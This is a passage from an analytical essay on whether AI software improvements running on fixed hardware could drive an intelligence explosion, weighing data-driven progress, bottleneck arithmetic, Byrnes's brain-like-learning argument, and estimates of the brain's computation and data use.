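*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from training data. Its main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that is almost identical in design to Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset that included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to the skills that models are tested on.

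Millidge, who works in the field, offers this as a judgement and admits to having no detailed evidence. Millidge suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, to see whether the design or the data makes the difference.

Patel and Han did much the same a year later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. That is far less than 12 × 3.7 = 44, so some of these gains seem to overlap,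 as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Experiments on small models may overstate the value of clean data. Patel and Han note that a small network has little capacity to spare, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it. Conversely, small-scale experiments understate the value of some model improvements, which mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down.

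Whether gains from better data would continue on fixed chips depends on where the data come from. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from it more carefully can bring only limited gains. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each. But experts work at human speed, and Millidge doubts that covering every skill by hand would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

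The usual reply is that AI systems could do this work too. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Patel and Han, says that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different selections of text and testing the resulting models. Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments alone might be enough to drive a software-only loop. These environments are simulated websites, terminals and tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost, but that post-training data may be easier to increase and to automate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several such obstacles, including the possible need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion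 but not stop it from accelerating.

I find the reply strongest where a computer can check the answers, because an AI system can then produce tasks and grade attempts without waiting for anyone. But Patel and Han did not test artificial data, so we cannot tell from their result whether it would replace the web text and human expertise behind the gains they measured.

### Parts that cannot improve much

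Some parts of an AI system are already close to their best. One example is kernels, small programs that each carry out one type of calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, kernels that run at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Faster kernels let the same chips finish a training run sooner, even though the number of operations stays the same, so these gains count towards the ceiling on fixed hardware.

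A low limit on one part need not matter much if the other parts can improve by many orders of magnitude. It does matter when every training run needs both kinds of part and their costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is the overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two necessary processes. Suppose that each process takes half of the compute today, so that A₁ and A₂ are both 2 and A is 1. AI researchers then improve only the second process.

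| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.82 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The first tenfold improvement in the second process gives most of the benefit. After that, the process uses so little compute that improving it further hardly matters. If it had used 99% of the compute at the start, the limit on the overall gain would have been a factor of 100 instead of 2.

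Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network, where a proper test needs a large training run. That could produce a growth spurt, a period of rapid progress that ends when the neglected parts take up most of the compute. Under the formula, a gain of six orders of magnitude, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, would require researchers to improve or eliminate every step that now takes more than a millionth of the compute.

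### Methods that nobody has looked for

All of this evidence concerns methods that people found while compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this growth may have influenced which methods were found. Developers who expected ever-larger training runs had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for methods that get more out of fixed compute. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed chips would look for the second kind.

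Ho accepts that such methods may exist but suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them. This argument is weaker if few people have looked, though university researchers with small budgets have for years had a reason to look. Large new gains still turn up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also cost much more to run.

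Tillman says that scale dependence can also favour a software explosion. A method that is useless in a small training run may be excellent in a large one, so each increase in compute could make new methods useful. A software-only loop that began after training runs had grown to 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that do not work at 10²⁷.

Fixed compute can also be very large. Suppose the transformer had never been invented and developers had kept scaling up LSTMs to 10²⁸ FLOP, the amount that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first automated researcher. If someone then discovered the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that it could match the best LSTM with about 1/16,000 of the compute, a downward gain of just over four orders of magnitude. A transformer trained with the full 10²⁸ FLOP would reach a loss that an LSTM would need about 700,000 times as much compute to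 match, an upward gain of nearly six orders of magnitude. These figures are only illustrative, because the curves come from training runs at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. But a single discovery of this size would take a software-only loop far beyond the point where Erdil and Barnett expect it to stop.

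## The case that one undiscovered learning method would close most of the gap

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the human brain learns by a fairly simple method that today's language models don't use and that nobody has yet worked out. He expects its discovery to have larger and faster effects than the transformer did. He thinks very little research or compute will then separate a system that looks irrelevant from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

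### What the brain is supposed to show

The argument starts from the size of the human genome, which holds at most 10⁹ bits, or one bit for every 100,000 of the brain's connections. That is too few to list the connections of a competent adult. The genome can only describe how to build a brain that acquires them, and the brain's method of learning has to fit into that description. Byrnes adds that not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people.

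The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, also looks much the same throughout. Byrnes describes about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole cortex, together with a few structures beneath it, is more or less a single learning method that starts from random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that sees, talks and invents things as people do. The existing simulations are toys, so Byrnes concludes that nobody has discovered the method yet.

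Finally, people master fields that nobody has shown them. They invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain design that evolved on the African savannah. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

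These premises are better evidence that the learning method is general than that it is simple. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which leaves room for many separate mechanisms. A short description can also be very hard to find. Guessing a ten-digit combination, for example, can take ten billion attempts. In an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes treated the idea that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" resembling a learning algorithm as a working assumption that he did not entirely believe. By 2025 he was defending it as his own view.

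### Why the last stretch would be short

In Byrnes's account, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to start from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would attract little attention until it could do things that language models couldn't, and Byrnes argues that by then it would already have all the essential parts. Further progress would come mostly from longer training and more or faster hardware. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

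He guesses that this last stretch would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch.

He makes an equally extreme guess about compute, that a brain-like system could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute used for the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²² FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first automated researcher, which is 500,000 times as much. The discovery would therefore cut the training compute needed by 5.7 orders of magnitude, near the top of their range of two to six for the gap between machines and the brain. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, ordinary software progress would take almost six years to achieve the same cut. Further gains would follow, because developers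 could then make the artificial brain larger and faster, and let copies share what they learn.

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of that year could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes researchers have had about three years to refine a widely known method. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For language models, one estimate of the same ratio is several hundred million. If the human ratio applied to such an AI, hardware that could run it could also train it.

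The published guesses are not quite consistent. At the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second that Byrnes quotes for the computer's graphics card, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years, yet he suggests that training on one consumer card might take "many months". Finishing that quickly would require roughly ten times less compute still. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

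### Yudkowsky's earlier version

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligent AI, asked how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He wanted people to write down the returns they assumed from self-improvement as curves, so that others could test them against history.

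Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and Yudkowsky argued that evolution kept adding it to our ancestors' brains because each addition was becoming more valuable, presumably thanks to better wiring. If so, their brains grew partly because their algorithms improved, and the growth doesn't show by itself how intelligence scales with size.

Yudkowsky also distrusted smooth trends. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written by a critic, quotes a passage in which he recalls a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph showed $1,000 computers matching one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on one line. Human engineers had produced the trend up to the point where a computer matched one brain. Yudkowsky asked why it should continue unchanged once machines could think as well as the engineers.

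Byrnes puts the break earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough formula is useful here:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate at which an AI improves can be expressed as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Yudkowsky emphasised optimisation power, which grows when AI takes over the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to become very small after the discovery, so that even a small human team would get a sudden jump. In his view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be past the important part.

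### What past progress could still tell us

If efficiency jumps like this, the annual growth rates in the previous section measure only how quickly people improve the present method. A new method would have its own scaling curve, as the transformer did, so we could not judge how far away the ceiling is from the current rate of progress.

Byrnes finds some support in the history of language models, though he admits that the analogy is not strong evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, leaving aside the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than about tenfold since 2018. He concludes that researchers get close to a method's limit fairly quickly. If they did the same with a brain-like method, improving it would not take decades of small steps. Such a method would also rely less on collected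 data, and its small training runs would make experiments quick.

Gundlach and colleagues give this case some support, because they traced most of the gain to two changes. Forethought is more cautious and considers the importance of such scale-dependent improvements only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

A learning method discovered now could deliver its benefit much faster than the transformer did, because large clusters already exist. The transformer's benefit arrived gradually, as training runs grew.

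### Small steps and early versions

The usual objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives counterexamples. Wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have come years earlier, and the mathematics of causal inference looked simple once Judea Pearl and others had worked it out.

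The objection has become stronger as computing has become cheaper. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated Byrnes in the comments, put the cost of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP costs around $13,000. Thousands of laboratories could afford to train Byrnes's system if they knew how, so a shortage of chips can't explain why none has, and the idea must be hard to find.

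Greenblatt's main argument is that before anyone matched the brain's efficiency, somebody would have a version of the method that needed a thousand times as much compute, and would run it on a huge cluster or combine it with a language model. This version could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence could run on a gaming card. Greenblatt also points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took years of work.

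Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from the level of a skilled human player to well beyond the best one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best people. At that rate, the same gain would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

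Byrnes replied that imitation would hamper a brain-like learner. If Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation, she would lose the habit of stopping to ask what he meant, and would probably understand less. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way to make human data useful, and that human brains may do little of this because people see so little data. I think Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Byrnes gives a reason one crude kind of imitation would fail, but his timetable holds only if every useful way of combining imitation with brain-like learning fails too.

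### How much evolution had already done

Another commenter argued that evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few, build something moderately clever and then spend years finding the rest. In reply, someone compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

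A deeper worry is that evolution did much of the learning. Over millions of generations, it could have tuned the brain's wiring and drives, such as curiosity, so that a child needs little experience. Researchers who found the learning rule would also have to reproduce that tuning. Byrnes accepts that some tuning matters, but thinks a small team could recover it by trial and error. The size of the genome supports his view, since everything evolution built into the brain had to fit into 125 megabytes. So does the short history of science, because evolution has had very little time to adapt people to it. But we can't infer from either fact how many trials it would take to find the right settings.

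The brain's learning method may also have been discovered already. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Biological networks can't learn in quite the way artificial ones do, so neuroscientists might not recognise a familiar algorithm in a brain.

### What language models have done since

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models could never found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, whatever training or tools their developers added. He also expected them to help find the new method only as ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries.

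The second prediction looks doubtful, given METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that can stay open for a long time despite a large prize and still have an elegant solution. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026. If AI can help settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for more than 160 years, it may also help find a new learning method. Byrnes said he wasn't sure he would care if it did, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. But if AI did help find the method, the jump would take place inside a software-only loop and make the loop much harder to forecast from its earlier speed.

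The first prediction still stands, and people still direct the research even at OpenAI. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data, and attributes recent gains more to wider and better training data. We would expect this if models still lacked the brain's method, but also if developers simply found it cheaper to buy data.

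### What would settle it

A language model that built and ran a large company on its own would refute Byrnes's claim about what such models can do. A brain-like system that started out useful but expensive and improved over several years would count against his prediction of a sudden jump. The best evidence in his favour would be a small training run, with little or no human text, that produced abilities language models lack and improved much faster with added compute.

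Nothing published in 2026 comes close to the factor of hundreds of thousands that Byrnes's argument needs. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained a network on patterns from simple grid simulations before giving it ordinary text, code or mathematics, and it then learned up to 1.6 times as fast. But the lack of a larger result is weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects the method to look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence. His claim that this last period will be short also becomes easier to defend as language models improve, because a new method must do more before anyone notices it and so will be closer to superintelligence when they do. However, the jump from the best existing AI will be smaller.

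The undiscovered method might also be a way of training rather than a new kind of network. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes using far more connections than the data seem to require and adjusting them by very large amounts at each step. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly until near the end of training, when it would settle on a solution that works well on new problems. Researchers who stop unpromising runs early could easily have missed this. The idea should be easier to test than a theory of the cortex, since the test needs only a very large network, unusual settings and a willingness to finish runs that look bad.

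## How much computation and data human learning takes

Forethought's estimate starts from the claim that a person becomes an expert with about 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, and Byrnes expects a brain-like method to manage with even less. Nobody has measured the figure. It comes from multiplying an estimate of how fast the brain computes by the length of a 30-year education:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

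The second number is reliable, because thirty years is 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds and leaving out sleep would reduce that by only a third. The first number is much less certain.

### Counting the brain's operations

The usual source for estimates of the human brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

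Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), shows where the central figure comes from. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

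That range also covers the computation needed to model what determines whether each neuron fires, at 100 to a million FLOP per second for each of the 10¹¹ neurons. The computation involved in learning, which changes the synapses, is harder to estimate, and Carlsmith calls it a significant source of uncertainty. The brain also uses other signals, including slow chemical ones, but Carlsmith expects them to add little computation because most are slower, less precise or less common.

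Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but not the fewest that would work. The estimate still helps locate the limit of software improvement. If a program that copied the brain's method would run on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then an expert's skills can be learned with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the best possible software needs no more than that.

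Other methods give a much wider spread. One scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought 10⁹ calculations per second would reproduce the retina's work, assuming it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output in more detail need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, and the neural network figures imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

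Another estimate starts from image recognition. A small network can label a picture using 10⁹ FLOP, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second. This is probably too low, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures.

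Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a conventional computer can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule and must erase about ten bits for each FLOP. A brain that uses 10 watts could then do no more than about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The true figure is probably far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects this method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

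The table shows how the choice affects the gap between machines and people. It compares 30 years of human learning with the 10²⁸ FLOP that Forethought assumed for the first automated researcher and the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-6 Astra.

| Brain, FLOP per second | 30 years of learning, FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁸ | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
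| 10¹³ | 10²² | 6 | 5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 4 | 3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | −2 | −3 |

Carlsmith's main range alone is enough to produce Forethought's estimated gap of two to six orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden meant that estimate to cover uncertainty about the machine's training compute as well, so its range should be wider. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP for a brain-like system is close to the figure in the first row. In the last row, a person uses a hundred times more computation than the automated researcher, so copying the brain would gain nothing.

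A low figure for the brain would also suggest that an AI could run on less compute. Forethought assumed that 10²¹ FLOP per second could do the work of a million people. If a brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same chips could run 100 million brains, so an AI that used them to do the work of a million people would be wasting 99% of that compute.

### A hundred million words

People also seem to learn from far less data. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. That is about 21,000 words a day, or a little over an hour of talk at five words a second. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on little data, limits entrants to the same 100 million words.

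Developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion English words, 150,000 times as many as the child has heard.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), which argues that the brain is close to the best possible design, uses a much higher count of ten billion words for an older person. That count assumes five words a second for 64 years, which would require somebody to be talking day and night. Even by that count, the model was trained on 1,500 times as many words.

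Neither ratio compares a person and a model of equal skill. The model gains a working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, while the child can pick up a new game from one explanation. Cannell infers from the scaling trends that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people do to match them.

Counting only words leaves out what children see. Cannell estimates that the eyes take in a new view about five times a second, and that each view holds about 100,000 bits after compression. Over 30 years that comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. At Cannell's ten bits per word, the model's 15 trillion words hold 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the person has had about three times as much data as the model.

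But a child learns very little from most of that visual data, since they see the same kitchen thousands of times. People who are blind from birth learn to talk, reason and do mathematics without any of it. Sight may well help a child learn what words refer to, but it can't be the main reason people need so few words to learn.

Children can also seek out what they most need to learn, by dropping a cup to see what happens or asking questions when they don't understand. This probably explains part of the difference, but a developer could do something similar in software. Cannell suggests using a small network to pick out the text from which a large one would learn most. To the extent that seeking out information explains the difference, AI software could still be improved in this way.

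Comparisons are easier where people and machines learn from similar material. In image recognition, they need similar amounts of data. According to Cannell, networks matched trained people on a standard test after learning from about 100 labelled pictures per category. Cannell says a person could look through the whole set in 40 hours, although the networks went through it several times.

People seem to learn the board game Go from about a hundredth as many games as the program AlphaZero needed. Cannell writes that AlphaZero reached champion level after 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years, but he seems to have made an arithmetic error. He describes 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, but gives the total as four million. Correcting this gives four million games, which is close to the 4.9 million that Carlsmith reports for AlphaGo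 Zero, a closely related program.

### What evolution could have supplied

Children could inherit some knowledge through evolution, but only as much as the genome can hold. At ten bits per word, the genome's 10⁹ bits equal 100 million words, about as many as the child hears by adolescence. So inherited knowledge could at most double the child's information, while the model has 150,000 times as much text as the child hears.

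This rules out a large store of inherited facts but not an inherited method of learning. A few thousand bits of program can help a learner far more than the same amount of text. For example, the code for a transformer is short, but Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that an older network would need thousands of times as much compute to match a large transformer.

If the brain's advantage is an inherited method, then the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the long evolutionary search that produced the method. That doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the 10²⁸ FLOP for the automated researcher also leaves out the developers' earlier experiments and failed runs. Both figures cover only the training of one learner after the method has been found. Once researchers had found the brain's method, they could reuse it without repeating the search.

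### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest of Forethought's gains beyond the brain depends on the claim that people have far too little data for the size of their brains. The calculation uses a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which relates a language model's loss to the number of its parameters, or adjustable numbers (N), and the number of tokens it learns from (D):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

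The 1.69 is again the unpredictable part of the text. The second term is the penalty for too small a network, and the third is the penalty for too little data. For the brain, we can count each of its 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each of the 10⁹ seconds in 30 years as a data point:

loss = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 = 2.94

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A network with 3 × 10⁸ parameters and 7 × 10⁹ tokens has a much better balance and the same total:

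loss = 1.69 + 0.533 + 0.719 = 2.94

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The brain-sized network would therefore need 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the benchmark, and the small one would need 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The small network's saving of 4.7 orders of magnitude over the brain-sized one is near the 4.5 that Besiroglu found for Forethought.

DeepMind fitted these constants to transformers trained on text. They imply that with a billion data points, a network of any size would have a loss of at least 2.93. As noted earlier, a network trained on so little data would be far below human level, so we can't use the formula to calculate the saving.

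The saving would depend on how much data a brain needs. Suppose the formula has the right shape for brains, but a brain needs only a 100,000th as much data, as the word counts roughly suggest. The constant in the data term then falls from 410.7 to 16.4, and the brain's two penalties become 0.007 for size and 0.049 for data. The network that reaches the same total with the least computation now has 2.3 × 10¹² parameters and trains on 5.3 × 10⁹ data points. It is 44 times smaller than the brain and uses 5.3 times as much data, so training it takes about an eighth as much computation. This reduces the saving from 4.7 orders of magnitude to 0.9.

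If brains also used their synapses better, so that both penalties fell by the same factor, the saving would return to 4.7. The little evidence available suggests, however, that the brain's advantage is only in how it uses data. Cannell infers from scaling trends that transformers may use their parameters about as efficiently as the brain does but use words far less efficiently. If so, the gain from more data would be near the bottom of Forethought's range of 10 to 100,000.

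### Getting more out of the same text

Developers have had little reason to use data sparingly while the web could supply more, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. They asked how well a language model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute.

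The experiments began with 200 million tokens of web text. The standard remedies for a shortage of data are to train on the same text several times and to make the network larger. Both helped up to a point, after which the networks began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the standard methods could reach was 3.75.

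The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, larger networks always did better, and the loss fell along a smooth curve that levelled off at 3.43.

The researchers then trained several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns only some of the useful patterns, and different networks learn different ones. As the number and size of the networks increased, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.17. The standard methods would need 5.17 times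 as much text to match that.

The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Training it with about 16 passes through the data would have taken roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under Chinchilla's rule, a network for the text they used would have 10 million parameters, and training it for a single pass would take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth as much.

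A software-only loop has a fixed amount of compute, and the method reduces the data needed by using more compute. It would therefore help a developer that had run out of text but not one that had run out of chips. Distillation can at least reduce the compute needed to run the result. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter network on the output of eight such networks, together with the original text, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

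They also tested the approach on a larger model that Meta had already trained, Llama 3.2 3B, using text about mathematics. The model's average score on three mathematics tests was 24.3 before the extra training.

| Extra training | Mathematics text, billions of tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
| Original settings | 4 | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches, repeated passes | 4 | 35.8 |
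| The same, eight networks averaged | 4 | 40.6 |
| Original settings | 73 | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. That is generous, because the run on the full 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. Smaller batches alone added almost four points to the run on 4 billion tokens, so better tuning might also have raised the full run's score.

The gains on web text were similar at every amount of text tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the factor of five would persist with more. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is only about a seventh of the factor of 150,000 that separates a language model from a child. But these gains came from well-known techniques and a setting that most developers had copied from older models, so existing methods still had unused potential.

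The experiments also moved closer to the brain's high ratio of connections to experience. Chinchilla's rule gives a network one parameter for every 20 tokens, while the five large networks together had 35 parameters for every token. A brain has about 100,000 synapses for every second of a 30-year education. Nobody has shown that artificial networks would keep improving up to a ratio like the brain's, and training them at that ratio would take enormous amounts of compute.

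### The argument that the brain is nearly optimal

If evolution has already made the brain close to the best possible learner, software that matched it would have little left to gain. Cannell makes this argument in *Brain Efficiency*, concluding that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power and a lifetime's data.

Most of Cannell's case is about hardware. He calculates that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a conventional computer of its size. DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the laws of physics allow far more efficient machines and that Cannell's limits are limits of engineering. Cannell replied that he meant only the kinds of computers people know how to build.

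Whoever is right about energy, we can learn little from that dispute about software on fixed chips because, as a commenter in the same discussion pointed out, an AI doesn't change the energy efficiency of its hardware by rewriting its code. The relevant question is whether the brain's algorithms are also close to the limit, and Cannell admits that his argument that they are is "softer and less quantitative".

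Part of that argument is about speed. People can recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about ten milliseconds. Recognition therefore takes the brain between a dozen and a hundred steps, which Cannell thinks is close to the minimum. He also notes that artificial networks trained on natural images develop much the same features as the early visual cortex. Because evolution and engineering produced these similar designs independently, he takes the similarity as a sign that the design is good.

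In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell adds that evolution improved the brain's learning methods over the same period as its hardware, so if it did well at one, it probably did well at the other.

Byrnes and other readers gave reasons to doubt this. One is that the brain's slowness ruled out methods that a computer could use. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of computing a sine, which takes hardly any memory if a program can use 200 steps but requires an enormous table of stored values if it has only two. Evolution could not have produced a visual system that needs 1,000 steps in a row, because the animal would react too late. Cannell replied that long sequences of steps waste energy fetching data from distant memory, so parallel methods are usually better. The commenter suggested combining the two, with a large parallel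 processor for most of the work and a small, fast one for the rest.

The similarity between brains and artificial networks is also weaker evidence of efficiency than it looks. It is clearest in the early stages of vision, where the task is simple and well understood, and two searches can settle on the same good design while missing a better one. Cannell answers that the cortex is a general learning system, so efficiency in vision suggests efficiency elsewhere. That may be true of the cortex's basic circuits, but it is little evidence about whether a different method could learn mathematics or AI research from fewer examples.

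Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his argument limits only how far AI could improve beyond it. He estimated that someone who knew what is still unknown about the brain could train a brain-sized model in about a month, at a cost of about $1 million. This would take around 1,000 graphics chips, because a single 2021 chip could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory. Together the chips could run 1,000 copies of the model, which would gather about 80 years of experience between them in that month.

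At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per copy, the month would take 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 1/400 of the 10²⁷ FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra and about 1/4,000 of what Forethought assumed for the first automated researcher. So even if Cannell's view of the brain is right, better software should be able to cut training compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

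## What information theory and complexity theory rule out

An example such as the brain can show that a level of efficiency is possible, but ruling out a better one takes a proof. Mathematicians have proved several lower bounds on how much data a learner needs. They know much less about the minimum computation it needs, and the limit on efficiency depends mostly on computation.

### The part of the data that nobody can predict

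Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. Before each toss, a forecaster states the probability of heads. The penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the side that came up.

| Stated probability of heads | Average penalty, bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 |
| 90% | 0.469 |
| 99% | 0.677 |

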